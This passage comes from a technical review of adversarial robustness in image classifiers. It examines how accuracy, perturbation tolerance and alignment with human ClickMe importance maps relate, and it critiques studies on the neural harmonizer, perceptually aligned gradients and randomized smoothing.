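$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \;\le\; r \;\le\; ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

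With a = 0.70 and b = −0.53, r can be anywhere from −0.98 to 0.23. If accuracy were the only link between tolerance and alignment, r would be −0.37, a weak correlation that allows many exceptions.

### Checks with other attacks

Linsley and colleagues repeated the tolerance measurement with ℓ∞ attacks and reported a correlation of 0.72, but they describe it in two ways. The main text gives it as the correlation between accuracy and ℓ∞ tolerance, and the appendix gives it as the correlation between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ tolerance. Either would support the claim that accurate networks take larger changes to fool, but the second would mean that the ranking of networks by tolerance changes a good deal between the norms. The ℓ∞ check doesn't bear on alignment, for the same reason that ruled out the fast gradient sign method.

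A second check used the attack of Carlini and Wagner, which takes many more steps and also tunes how heavily to penalise the size of the change. It was too slow for the full collection, so the researchers ran it on 50 convolutional networks and 50 transformers with 100 photographs. The results correlated with those of the three-step attack at 0.71 for tolerance and 0.87 for alignment. The better attack therefore changed many networks' tolerance rankings but left the alignment rankings much the same, so the decline in alignment depends less on the choice of attack than the finding about tolerance does.

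### Errors in the measured size

Three steps are very few for an attack. In *AttackBench* (2025), Cinà, Rony and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks, allowing each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For most attacks this comes to 1,000 steps, which they treat as enough for an attack to settle. A search of ten rounds with three steps each takes 30 steps in total.

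Cinà and colleagues scored each attack by how close its changes came to the smallest found by any attack, with 100% for an attack that always matched them. A single-step ℓ2 attack on CIFAR-10 scored 37.9%. On ImageNet, plain repeated gradient steps much like those of PGD, combined with a search over budgets, scored 97.3%, close to the best ℓ2 attack at 98.6%. The general method that Linsley and colleagues chose is therefore sound, and its weakness is the number of steps. Details of the code can matter just as much. Two versions of one strong attack, given the same allowance on ImageNet, scored 95.9% and 36.2% for ℓ2, and the main difference that Cinà and colleagues identified was their default loss functions.

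A single step in the right direction is enough for a linear classifier because its gradient is the same everywhere. The more a network's gradient changes between the original image and the decision boundary, the more an attack with few steps will overshoot. If this change is greater in large transformers than in older convolutional networks, a three-step attack would overestimate the transformers' tolerance more, but the study doesn't establish whether this is the case.

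Mistakes on unaltered images are another source of bias. The search, as the paper describes it, does not exclude photographs that a network already misclassifies. Any change to such a photograph counts as successful, so the search shrinks the budget to its lower limit of 0.001, and the photograph adds almost nothing to the average. If two networks were equally hard to fool on the photographs they classify correctly, but one was right 90% of the time and the other 70%, the first would get a tolerance about 29% higher. This alone produces some of the correlation between accuracy and tolerance.

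Cinà and colleagues describe the same problem for the area under a curve of robust accuracy against the budget. This area equals the average smallest change if images the network misclassifies from the start count as zero. They warn that the areas for different networks are not directly comparable, because each curve starts at the network's accuracy on unaltered images. They correct for this difference before averaging across networks.

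Image size also distorts comparisons of ℓ2 size. Suppose someone doubles the resolution of the 101-pixel image by splitting every pixel into four identical copies, and divides each weight by four so that every score stays the same. This halves the ℓ2 norm of the weights and doubles the smallest ℓ2 change. The object-only classifier's smallest change rises from 2 to 4, although the picture and the alteration look the same as before. The networks in the study kept their own preprocessing, and their input sizes differed. EVA-giant takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, so an alteration that looks the same to a person has 1.5 times the ℓ2 size it would have at 224 by 224. Dividing each ℓ2 size by the square root of the number of values would remove this effect.

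The units are also unclear. Linsley and colleagues search a range of 0.001 to 10 and report that the attack succeeded on every image for every network, so no average tolerance could exceed 10. Yet they report averages of 23.95 for an adversarially trained ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, and 14.69 for one trained with the harmonizer.

They also state that they kept attacked images within the pixel range from 0 to 255, but the distances can hardly be on that scale. An ℓ2 change of 10 spread evenly over 150,528 values would move each by about 0.03 of a level, and saving the picture as an ordinary image file would erase it. Attacks that small could not be visible, yet the attacks on the largest transformers were. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same change would move each value by 6 to 7 levels, which is far more plausible.

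The mismatch might arise because the limit was set on the scale used before preprocessing, while the distances were measured after it. Most image networks preprocess a picture by subtracting an average from each colour and dividing by a typical spread, often about 0.226 on a scale from 0 to 1. A limit of 10 before that step corresponds to about 44 after it, so an average of 23.95 would be within the limit. Alternatively, the researchers may have raised the limit for the most resistant networks. If they did measure distances after preprocessing, the same visible change would count as less than half as large for some networks as for the others, because those networks divide by 0.5.

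A high tolerance does not make a network robust at the usual attack budgets. If 23.95 is a distance after preprocessing, it corresponds to about 5.4 on the scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ attack with the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 can change a 224 by 224 image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 6.1, and the larger images that EVA-giant takes by up to 9.1. Such an attack could therefore fool a network with that tolerance on many images.

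An average also doesn't show how much the required change varies between images. Suppose one network needs a change of size 1 on 60 photographs out of 100 and of size 9 on the other 40, while a second network needs a change of size 4 on every photograph. The averages are 4.2 and 4, but at an ℓ2 budget of 3, the first network still classifies 40 photographs correctly and the second all 100. Linsley and colleagues suggest that scale may be enough for "defanging" attacks, because people can detect changes large enough to fool the biggest networks. Their measurements support the weaker claim that a short attack needs a larger average change to fool today's most accurate networks than to fool older ones.

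### What an importance map leaves out

ClickMe maps record which parts of a photograph are informative. A high correlation with them means that the attack changed those parts most, whatever the change looks like. Meaningless speckle confined to a monkey's face could score as highly as a change that gave the monkey a dog's face, though only the second would show a person why the model's answer changed. An attack that added a small, recognisable dog in a corner of the picture would have low alignment, yet anyone looking at the result would understand the new answer. High alignment is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a counterfactual explanation.

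Linsley and colleagues used the measure differently. They reasoned that an attack on the features people rely on would affect people as well as the network, and would no longer be deceptive because both would make the same mistake. The study measured where the attacks fell but did not test this prediction about human vision. It did not show people the attacked images to see whether their answers changed.

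The texture of an attack could also lower its score. ClickMe players painted with bubbles 14 pixels wide, so the maps are smooth, while adversarial noise can vary sharply from one pixel to the next. Even an attack that stayed inside the right region might agree poorly with the map. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) compared ClickMe maps with maps of the features important to each network's decisions, and the more accurate networks agreed less with people. That trend remained after the researchers reduced the resolution of the maps by factors of 4 and 16, so fine grain alone didn't cause it. However, the study tested importance maps, and its result may not carry over to attacks, even those that start from the same gradient.

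The absolute numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. A typical image has only two or three maps, so a second group of players would not reproduce the first group's map exactly, and a network cannot be expected to reach a correlation of 1. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) divides each correlation with ClickMe by the agreement between people, so that 1 means a network matches people as well as people match each other. The 2023 study reports raw correlations, so MixNet-L's 0.38 may be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks, although correcting for agreement would not change the order of the networks.

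### Differences between the networks

The 283 networks differ in many ways. EVA-giant, for example, is a transformer with a larger input and far more training data than MixNet-L, and any of these differences could affect where attacks fall. Accuracy rises with most of them, so it is hard to identify the cause from accuracy.

The trade-off may partly reflect a difference between architectures. Transformers were more tolerant and less aligned than convolutional networks. Even if tolerance and alignment were unrelated within each family, a plot of both families together would slope downwards, because the transformers would sit below and to the right of the convolutional networks. Reporting the relationship separately for each family would show how much of the trade-off comes from this difference.

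A controlled experiment changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. Chang Ortega and colleagues did this for the training objective. They used joint energy-based models, in which one network both assigns a class to an image and estimates how probable the image itself is. If f(x)[y] is the network's score for class y, the model takes the probability of image x to be

$$p(x) = \frac{\sum_y \exp(f(x)[y])}{Z}$$

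where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. One part of the training rewards correct labels, and the other rewards the network for giving real images high probability. A setting called α fixes the balance, from 0 for labels only to 1 for image probability only. They trained 11 networks along this range with the same architecture and data, and compared maps of the features each ImageNet network used with ClickMe. The best agreement with people lay between the two ends.

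Only the objective varied, so it must have caused the change in agreement with ClickMe. A training recipe can therefore change such a measure without a better architecture or more data. The result does not carry over directly to the 283 networks, because it concerns attribution maps rather than attacks, and because the ImageNet versions worked on images that another network had first compressed.

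The researchers deliberately raised tolerance in only four of the 283 networks, by training them to resist attacks with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest budget is about six times the usual one for ImageNet. If high tolerance itself pushed attacks away from the features people use, these networks' attacks should have been badly aligned, but their alignment was moderate. The way the ready-made networks became accurate therefore explains their trade-off better than any general effect of tolerance does. This fits the object-only classifier, which gains tolerance by ignoring the background.

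### The 2025 version and newer networks

*Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 workshop version of the study by Feng, Linsley and colleagues, measured tolerance as the size of the smallest change that alters a network's decision, a standard measure called "minimum-norm" robustness. Minimum-norm attacks look for this change directly, without the search over budgets that PGD needs. The new measure is closer to what tolerance is meant to capture, and it resolves the objection to using three steps if the new search runs long enough to settle. More accurate networks were still more tolerant, and the changes that fooled them were still less aligned with the features people use.

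The account of adversarial training changed more. The 2023 paper treated adversarially trained networks as a partial exception to the trade-off. In the later version, Feng and colleagues present adversarial training and harmonization as two methods that significantly raise both tolerance and alignment, but only harmonized networks keep their accuracy on ImageNet. The 2023 paper also held that scale and suitable training could make networks less sensitive to attacks, while the later version claims only that adding such training to the current growth of models can do so "at least partially".

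No independent group appears to have repeated the attack measurements on newer networks. The nearest update, by the original researchers, is *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025), which compared hundreds of networks from TIMM with people's ClickMe maps, using smoothed gradients of each network's decision instead of attacks. An adversarially trained ResNet50 agreed best with people and captured about half the variance in their maps. Agreement fell steeply among networks more accurate than this one.

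They describe agreement with people as rising and then falling with accuracy among the best-aligned networks at each level of accuracy, with the peak at an adversarially trained network. They attribute the fall to the most accurate networks having begun to use cues that people don't rely on, such as background textures. But the peak comes from a single training method. Without adversarially trained networks, it would be lower and might occur at a different accuracy, so it cannot be read simply as the accuracy at which networks stopped seeing like people.

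The type of network that ranks best also depends on the measure. In 2023, attacks on adversarially trained networks had only moderate alignment and affected the background at least as much as the object. When measured by smoothed gradients, an adversarially trained network ranks first. The difference may come from the smoothing, from the changed collection of networks, or from the fact that a gradient describes the decision at the original image, while an attack has to move the image to the decision boundary. The decline among the most accurate networks appears by both measures, which is a reason to trust it more than any single ranking.

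All of these comparisons rely on ClickMe, and Serre co-authored every paper that made them. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) used other benchmarks to test more broadly whether networks that resemble human or animal vision more closely are also harder to attack. Average alignment scores correlated only weakly with robustness, but some individual benchmarks predicted it strongly, particularly those that measure how much a network responds to texture or shape. The strength of the correlation between robustness and "human alignment" therefore depends on which aspect of human vision the benchmark tests, and ClickMe tests only the location of important features.

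## Training networks to use the image regions people use

Linsley and colleagues trained 14 networks with the neural harmonizer to test whether a network becomes harder to fool when it relies on the parts of an image that people use, which a comparison of ready-made networks cannot show. The harmonizer, introduced in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, adds a penalty to ordinary training that grows as the network's input gradient differs more from the human importance map for the same image.

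### The harmonizer's loss

For an image x with correct label y, let g be the network's gradient map, which records how strongly its output responds to each pixel, and let φ be the ClickMe map. The harmonizer minimises

$$\lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert \big(z(P_i(g))\big)^+ - \big(z(P_i(\phi))\big)^+ \right\rVert_2 \;+\; L_{CE}(f_\theta, x, y) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

L_CE is cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. The sum of squared weights is weight decay, a standard term that discourages large weights. The sum over i is the penalty for disagreeing with people, and λ₁ sets how much it counts.

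P_i produces level i of a Gaussian pyramid, a series of progressively blurrier and smaller copies of a map. P₁ leaves the map unchanged. At full resolution, a speckled gradient matches a smooth human map poorly even when it highlights the right region. Blurring averages out the speckle at coarse levels, so the penalty there depends mainly on which region the gradient highlights.

The function z standardises a map by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This is necessary because a ClickMe map has a fixed scale but a gradient does not. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten, for example, makes the gradients ten times larger without changing the predicted classes. Without standardisation, much of the penalty would depend on the gradient's overall size instead of where in the image it is large, and the penalty's weight relative to the classification loss would shift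 during training.

The plus sign stands for rectification, which keeps the values above a map's mean and sets the rest to zero. Players painted the informative parts of the images, so their maps give almost no information about the relative importance of two background patches. After rectification, the network's responses to unimportant patches can differ from one another without penalty, as long as they stay below the map's mean.

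Suppose an image has four patches, with a human map of (0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1) and a gradient map of (0.002, 0.006, 0.001, 0.003). Standardisation and rectification turn these into (1.51, 0.30, 0, 0) and (0, 1.60, 0, 0), and the distance between them is 2.0. The distance comes from the network responding too little to the first patch and too much to the second. The last two patches add nothing because both maps are zero there. Multiplying the gradient map by 1,000 would not change the result.

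The training set included ClickMe maps for nearly 200,000 images, and the penalty applied only to those. The remaining ImageNet photographs contributed only the classification loss. The objective does not involve attacks or reward a network for needing large perturbations to change its answer.

### Attacks on harmonized networks

A harmonized ResNet50 had a perturbation tolerance of 14.69, while an adversarially trained ResNet50 had 23.95. Linsley and colleagues describe the harmonized network's tolerance as approaching that of the adversarially trained one, although it is only 61% as large. The harmonized network was 14% more accurate on ImageNet, with an accuracy of 77.17%. If the 14% means percentage points, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was about 63%.

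That difference in accuracy makes the tolerance gap look smaller than it is, because photographs that a network already misclassifies add almost nothing to its average tolerance. If both networks were as accurate on the 1,000 test photographs as on ImageNet generally, the harmonized network's tolerance on correctly classified photographs was about 19, compared with about 38 for the adversarially trained network.

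The harmonizer acts directly on the input gradient, which PGD also follows. A training method that reshapes gradients can make a gradient-based attack search poorly without making the network harder to fool, a problem known as gradient masking. The three-step attack could not reveal this. Linsley and colleagues ran the slower Carlini and Wagner attack on 100 networks, but they do not say whether any were harmonized, and that attack follows gradients too. An attack that uses only the network's outputs would be a better check on the figure of 14.69.

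Harmonization has a clearer effect on where attacks change the image. Successful attacks on harmonized networks distorted the monkey's face and left the rest of the picture alone. Attacks on all the other networks, including the adversarially trained ones, changed the surroundings as much as the object or more. To test the difference, Linsley and colleagues compared the average adversarial alignment of the harmonized networks with that of the most aligned unharmonized network, and reported T(999) = 15.63.

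The test was probably paired across the 1,000 photographs, since it has 999 degrees of freedom. In that case, the average difference was about half the standard deviation of the differences across photographs (T = 15.63, and 15.63/√1000 ≈ 0.49). If the differences followed a bell curve, the harmonized networks did better on roughly 69% of photographs. The result would very probably hold for a new set of photographs, but it is weaker evidence about new architectures, since ten of the 14 networks are versions of two designs.

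### The accuracy of the 14 networks

| Network | λ | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with human maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 2 | 69.3% | 61.5% |
| ResNet50 | 2 | 77.17% | 45.0% |
| EfficientNet B0 | 20 | 77.51% | 52.3% |
| ViT B16 | 5 | 75.7% | 72.6% |
| ConvNext Tiny | 1 | 75.9% | 73.2% |
| ConvNext Tiny | 2 | 75.8% | 73.3% |
| ConvNext Tiny | 3 | 75.8% | 74.5% |
| ConvNext Tiny | 5 | 75.5% | 72.1% |
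| ConvNext Tiny | 8 | 75.6% | 71.1% |
| ConvNext Tiny | 10 | 75.4% | 73.2% |
| MaxViT Tiny | 1 | 78.6% | 45.3% |
| MaxViT Tiny | 2 | 78.4% | 46.8% |
| MaxViT Tiny | 5 | 78.5% | 57.6% |
| MaxViT Tiny | 10 | 78.1% | 59.0% |

The last column probably uses the measure from *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, which is the correlation between gradient maps and ClickMe maps divided by 0.66, the correlation between the maps of two halves of the players. By that measure, the best of 84 ordinary networks, a DenseNet121, reached 38%, which is lower than every network in the table.

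The penalty seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. A tenfold increase in λ lowered the accuracy of both ConvNext Tiny and MaxViT Tiny by half a point. The 2022 study found that harmonized versions of four networks were more accurate than versions trained only to classify. In the 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues trained comparison versions of the ViT, EfficientNet, ConvNext and MaxViT networks without the penalty, but the table leaves out their accuracy. ConvNext Tiny usually reaches about 82% with its designers' longer training. The small effect of λ suggests that the shorter training explains most of the shortfall, but confirming this would require the accuracy of the comparison networks.

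Increasing the penalty weight λ did not always increase agreement with people. Agreement rose from 45.3% to 59.0% for MaxViT Tiny as λ increased, but stayed between 71% and 75% for ConvNext Tiny.

None of the 14 networks is as accurate as the networks that made the trade-off look worst. The most accurate reached 78.6%, compared with 89.57% for EVA-giant. Linsley and colleagues harmonized only networks trained solely on ImageNet, because ClickMe covers only ImageNet images. They expect larger networks would also benefit, perhaps with computer-generated importance maps for unannotated images. This is still a conjecture, and attacks on the largest networks fall furthest from the object.

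### Training and testing on the same kind of map

The harmonizer trains a network's gradients to match ClickMe maps, and adversarial alignment then measures how well attacks on that network match ClickMe maps. The networks could not have memorised the test maps, because the 1,000 test photographs came from ImageNet's validation set and the training maps from its training set. But both sets of maps come from the same game, with the same brush and the same players' habits.

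The attack is also close to the quantity that training shapes. With cross-entropy, when only the correct class y and one rival r have any real probability, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_x L = p_r\,(\nabla_x f_r - \nabla_x f_y)$$

where f_y and f_r are the two scores and p_r is the probability of the rival. An ℓ2 attack takes its steps along this gradient. If the harmonizer has concentrated the gradient of the correct class's score on the monkey's face, the attack will tend to change the face too. The match is not guaranteed, because the rival's gradient also matters and the attack moves away from the original image. Still, an improvement in adversarial alignment mostly confirms that the harmonizer's training worked on new photographs.

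Photographers usually put the object in the middle of the picture. In the 2022 study, the average of all the ClickMe maps, used as the prediction for every image, matched individual maps more closely than half of the 84 networks did. A harmonized network could therefore raise its score somewhat just by shifting its gradients towards the centre of every image. Comparing an attack with the map for its own photograph and with maps for other photographs would show how much of the score depends on the particular object.

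The same objection does not apply to tolerance, because the maps carry no information about how large a perturbation a network should tolerate, and standardisation removes the size of the gradient from the penalty. If a stronger attack confirmed the higher tolerance, it would be a real side effect of the training. That would not show that the human information caused it, since any penalty that smooths a network's gradients might help. Training a network in the same way, but pairing each photograph with the map from a different one, would test whether the human information matters.

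*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* also tested networks on maps that the harmonizer did not use. These maps came from Clicktionary, the earlier two-player version of ClickMe in which a person did the guessing, and cover 200 photographs that are not in ClickMe. Harmonized networks agreed with them better than ordinary versions of the same networks did. This rules out the objection that the networks had learned what helped the guessing network in ClickMe, but Clicktionary maps still record where people clicked.

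The same study also gave 199 people a rapid animal-detection test like the one that checked the ClickMe maps, with between 1% and 100% of each picture's important pixels visible against a background of noise. The researchers compared how people's and networks' performance changed as more of the object appeared. They used Clicktionary maps to choose which pixels to reveal, but based the score on people's answers. Brain recordings offer another test without clicks. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) compared 135 networks with recordings from inferotemporal cortex, a part of the primate brain involved in recognising objects, and its researchers trained six harmonized networks in addition.

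Neither kind of test involves attacks, and Linsley and colleagues scored the attacks only against ClickMe. To test directly whether the attacks mislead people, researchers could show them images from attacks on harmonized and ordinary networks, with changes of the same size, and measure which attacks changed their answers more.

### Aligned gradients without adversarial training

Networks that resist attacks often have perceptually aligned gradients as a by-product, meaning that a change to the image along the gradient for a class adds features that people recognise as that class. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, asked whether the reverse holds. To find out, they needed a network with aligned gradients that had never seen an attacked image, since otherwise any robustness could have come from the adversarial training. They trained networks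 with the loss

$$L_{CE}(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{c=1}^{C} \Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f_\theta(x)_c,\; g(x, c)\big)\Big)$$

where f_θ(x)_c is the score for class c, C is the number of classes and g(x, c) is a target gradient, the direction in which image x should change to look more like class c. The cosine compares only directions. The penalty for a class is 0 if the network's gradient points the same way as the target, 1 if the two are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.

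The harmonizer's target is a map of locations that stays the same whatever class the image might turn into, whereas Ganz and colleagues use a target that gives a full direction of change for each class, including whether each pixel should become lighter or darker. They built substitutes for these directions because people can't supply them.

Three of them simply point from the image towards a representative of the class, so that g(x, c) = r_c − x. The representative can be one arbitrary training image of the class, the average of all its training images, or the image of that class nearest to x. The fourth comes from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in small steps. To do this, it estimates in which direction a noisy image x_t has to move to become more probable, either as an image in general or as an image of class c. By Bayes' rule, the difference between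 the two directions is the direction that makes the class more probable:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(c \mid x_t) = \nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t \mid c) - \nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t)$$

The noise level has to be moderate. With too much noise, the direction has little to do with the particular image. With too little, the two estimates are almost identical, so their difference is meaningless.

Ganz and colleagues then measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, they found the following.

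| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ2 budget 0.5 | ℓ∞ budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Target: one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Target: class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Target: nearest image | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Target: diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

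Training on the diffusion targets gave most of the ℓ2 robustness that adversarial training gives, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 15 points. Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack was 23.97%, far below the roughly 70% that Bartoldson and colleagues reported as the best result by 2024, which used much larger networks and far more data.

The method also improved robustness on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, it raised ℓ2 robust accuracy from zero to 29.25%, close to the 30.51% of ℓ2 adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet (200 classes, 64 by 64 pixel images), it raised robust accuracy from 2.37% to 25.21%. The method did best on STL, which has only 5,000 training images, reaching 65.96% against 46.33% for the better of two adversarially trained networks. A small vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 also did better with diffusion targets (61.02%) than with adversarial training (42.99%).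 Adversarial training needs a lot of data and is known to work poorly on transformers trained from scratch, so these last two comparisons partly reflect its weaknesses.

### Was the gain real?

Training a network's gradients could cause gradient masking. Testing with AutoAttack partly addresses this concern, because it does not rely on gradients alone. Ganz and colleagues also ran seven other attacks, including blur, reduced contrast and salt-and-pepper noise. Their network did better than an ℓ2 adversarially trained one against five of them, and slightly worse against blended noise and an attack that changes as few values as possible.

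When the ℓ2 attack budget was doubled to 1, the network trained with the penalty had 30.43% robust accuracy, compared with 18.81% for the network adversarially trained at 0.5. When the ℓ∞ budget was doubled to 16/255, it had 1.92%, compared with 8.02% for the network adversarially trained for ℓ∞ attacks. The method also worked on other architectures, including VGG-16, where it raised ℓ2 robust accuracy from 0.20% to 42.03%. Combining the penalty with existing adversarial training methods improved robust accuracy against the attacks used in training by 0.91 points in one case and 2.24 in another, and against attacks of the other norm by 3.89 and 5.25 points.

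These checks are strong evidence that the penalty produced some robustness. It is less certain that the robustness came from the gradients' resemblance to human perception. The training used no human data, and Ganz and colleagues judged alignment by looking at the images that large targeted attacks produced, because no agreed numerical measure exists. They reported that a larger λ gave both more recognisable changes and more robustness. This would happen if alignment caused robustness, but also if the penalty improved the two separately.

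The results with crude targets are the best reason for doubt. With one arbitrary image as the target for each class, the network reached 46.63% robust accuracy under ℓ2 attacks. Changing an image toward such a target produces a faint overlay of two pictures, which few people would consider the way to turn a frog into a horse.

Such robustness could come from the one-image targets themselves. The vector r_c − x is the gradient of −½‖x − r_c‖², so a network whose gradients matched these targets exactly, in both length and direction, would score each class by how close the input is to that class's representative. The boundary between two classes would then lie halfway between two whole images, and an attack would have to cover a good part of the distance between them. A classifier that simple would do badly on CIFAR-10, and the actual networks clearly did not become one. But training that moved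 a network even partway toward such a classifier would make its decisions depend on more of the image and harder to flip, whether or not people found its gradients meaningful.

Other researchers have found that training for small input gradients, in any direction, also makes networks more robust. Ganz and colleagues' cosine penalty ignores the gradient's length, but the length might still have changed during training. Measuring it would help to show whether smaller gradients explain the robustness. Their results support the claim that training a network's gradients to point towards other classes makes it more robust. The stronger claim, that human-like perception does so, would need a control with target gradients that are just as smooth and just as predictive of the class but that people find meaningless.

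The harmonizer uses human data, but Linsley and colleagues tested its effect on tolerance only with a short gradient-based attack. Ganz and colleagues tested the cosine penalty with strong attacks but used no human data.

### Human-likeness and robustness across 144 networks

*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* reports a weak average link between human-likeness and robustness, which counts against the general claim that human-like vision makes networks harder to fool. Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested 144 networks on 105 benchmarks from BrainScore, a library for comparing networks with biological vision. Neural benchmarks compare a network's internal activity with brain recordings, behavioural benchmarks compare its answers and mistakes with people's, and engineering benchmarks measure performance on difficult images, such as blurred ones. They then attacked each network with AutoAttack at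 ℓ∞ budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255.

| Average score on | Variance explained, budget 0.25/255 | Budget 0.5/255 | Budget 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural benchmarks | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural benchmarks | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering benchmarks | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

The weak link between a network's robustness and how closely its behaviour resembles people's weakens further as the attacks get stronger. At the largest budget tested, which is only a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet, the resemblance doesn't predict robustness.

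Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better. Among the neural ones, the best predictor at the largest budget compared networks with the responses of V2, an early visual area of the brain, to natural textures. Among the engineering ones, the best predictors used images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Networks that classified these images by shape, as people do, tended to be more robust. Some benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness, including many of the behavioural ones at the two larger budgets.

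Hoak, Li and McDaniel call these individual correlations strong, but the scale of their chart runs only from −0.4 to 0.4, and a correlation of 0.4 corresponds to about 16% of the variance in the ranks. They computed 315 correlations, 105 at each of three budgets. With 144 networks, the largest of 315 correlations between unrelated quantities would be about 0.25 by chance, so those near 0.4 are probably real and those near 0.2 are weak evidence of a relationship.

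The correlations also don't establish causation. The most robust networks had similar scores across the benchmarks. If most of them were adversarially trained, that training could explain both their robustness and how they handle texture and shape.

The researchers also left out seven networks whose first layer imitates the primary visual cortex, because AutoAttack did not run properly on them. They suspect that gradient masking explains earlier reports that these networks were robust. Those reports had been prominent evidence for the idea that brain-like vision improves security.

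Earlier work had found that networks trained to match human brain responses become more robust, and more so when the responses come from later visual areas. In *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that such networks also rely less on fine detail and more on coarse detail and the band of medium detail that people use to recognise objects. To test whether these preferences cause the robustness, they trained networks to have them without matching the networks to the brain. These networks were no more robust.

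## Why attacks on robust classifiers look meaningful

In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues reported the link that Ganz and colleagues later tested in reverse. They plotted input gradients as images for networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a simplified ImageNet with a few broad classes such as "dog" and "crab". The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks showed edges and other visible features of the object.

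They then ran PGD with a far larger budget than in training. Attacks on ordinary networks produced noisy versions of the original image, but attacks on robust networks often produced something that looked like a member of another class. Gradually blending the original image into the attacked one gave a plausible series of intermediate pictures.

Tsipras and colleagues attributed this to shared invariance. People ignore small pixel changes, so a network trained to ignore them too should respond to images more as people do. This explains what a robust network ignores, but not why the changes it still responds to should look like a dog. The background-only classifier also ignores small changes, but attacks on it never change the object.

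### Generating pictures with a classifier

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) ran targeted attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and got images that resembled the target class. The same procedure filled in missing patches, turned sketches into photograph-like images and generated new pictures from blurry random starting points.

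The attacks that turned one class into another had an ℓ2 budget of 300, on pixel values from 0 to 1, while the simplified ImageNet network was trained with a budget of 3.5. Two images of 224 by 224 pixels can be at most 388 apart, and two images of pure random noise are typically about 158 apart, so a budget of 300 hardly limits the change. The resulting pictures show which features raise the score for "dog", but not the smallest change that would have produced the answer "dog", which a counterfactual requires.

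Santurkar and colleagues measured the quality of their generated pictures with two scores. The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier gives confident and varied answers. Their ImageNet pictures scored 259, above the 233 of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower values are better. BigGAN scored 7.4 and their pictures scored 36.0. Santurkar and colleagues pointed out that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks as well, so the Inception Score probably overstates their quality.

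Attacks on robust classifiers don't always change the object. A network trained against ℓ∞ attacks to tell horses from zebras seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky, and attacks meant to turn zebras into horses failed to do so. Robust training had made this reliance on the sky visible but had not removed it. A network trained against ℓ2 attacks on the same photographs gave sensible results.

### Randomized smoothing

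Adversarial training might have produced these pictures through some peculiarity of its own, since it shows the network attacked images throughout training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomized smoothing, which averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of an image:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[f(x+\eta)\right]$$

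Here η is random noise added independently to every pixel value, and σ is its typical size. The smoothed network's answer provably stays the same within a certain ℓ2 distance of the image. In the main experiments, the underlying ResNet-50 was trained on noisy images, without any adversarial attacks. Targeted attacks of size 40 on the smoothed network still produced recognisable features of the target class.

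At a noise level of σ = 1, attacks tended to paint a single object, while at σ = 0.25 they scattered features of the target class over the image. Even the better pictures often lacked overall coherence. For example, one solar dish was made of several overlapping dishes. Attacks that raised the target class's score gave more convincing pictures than attacks that lowered the loss.

Kaur and colleagues used "perceptually aligned gradients" to mean this ability to generate pictures, whereas Ganz and colleagues used it to refer to the gradient itself. The distinction matters because a gradient describes the network at one image, while a large attack follows gradients through hundreds of different images.

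In all three studies, the researchers judged the resemblance to a class by eye. They showed randomly chosen examples in two of the studies, which limits cherry-picking, but did not ask other people what they saw in any of the three. The 2020 review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* repeated the claim that robust networks have human-aligned gradients. It noted that a proper test would need human subjects and a rigorous definition of alignment, but supplied neither.

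### The data manifold

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) gave the first detailed explanation. It assumes that natural images lie on a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible images. Choosing pixel values at random almost always gives static. Turning a dog's head in a photograph or changing the light moves the image along the surface, while adding speckle moves it off.

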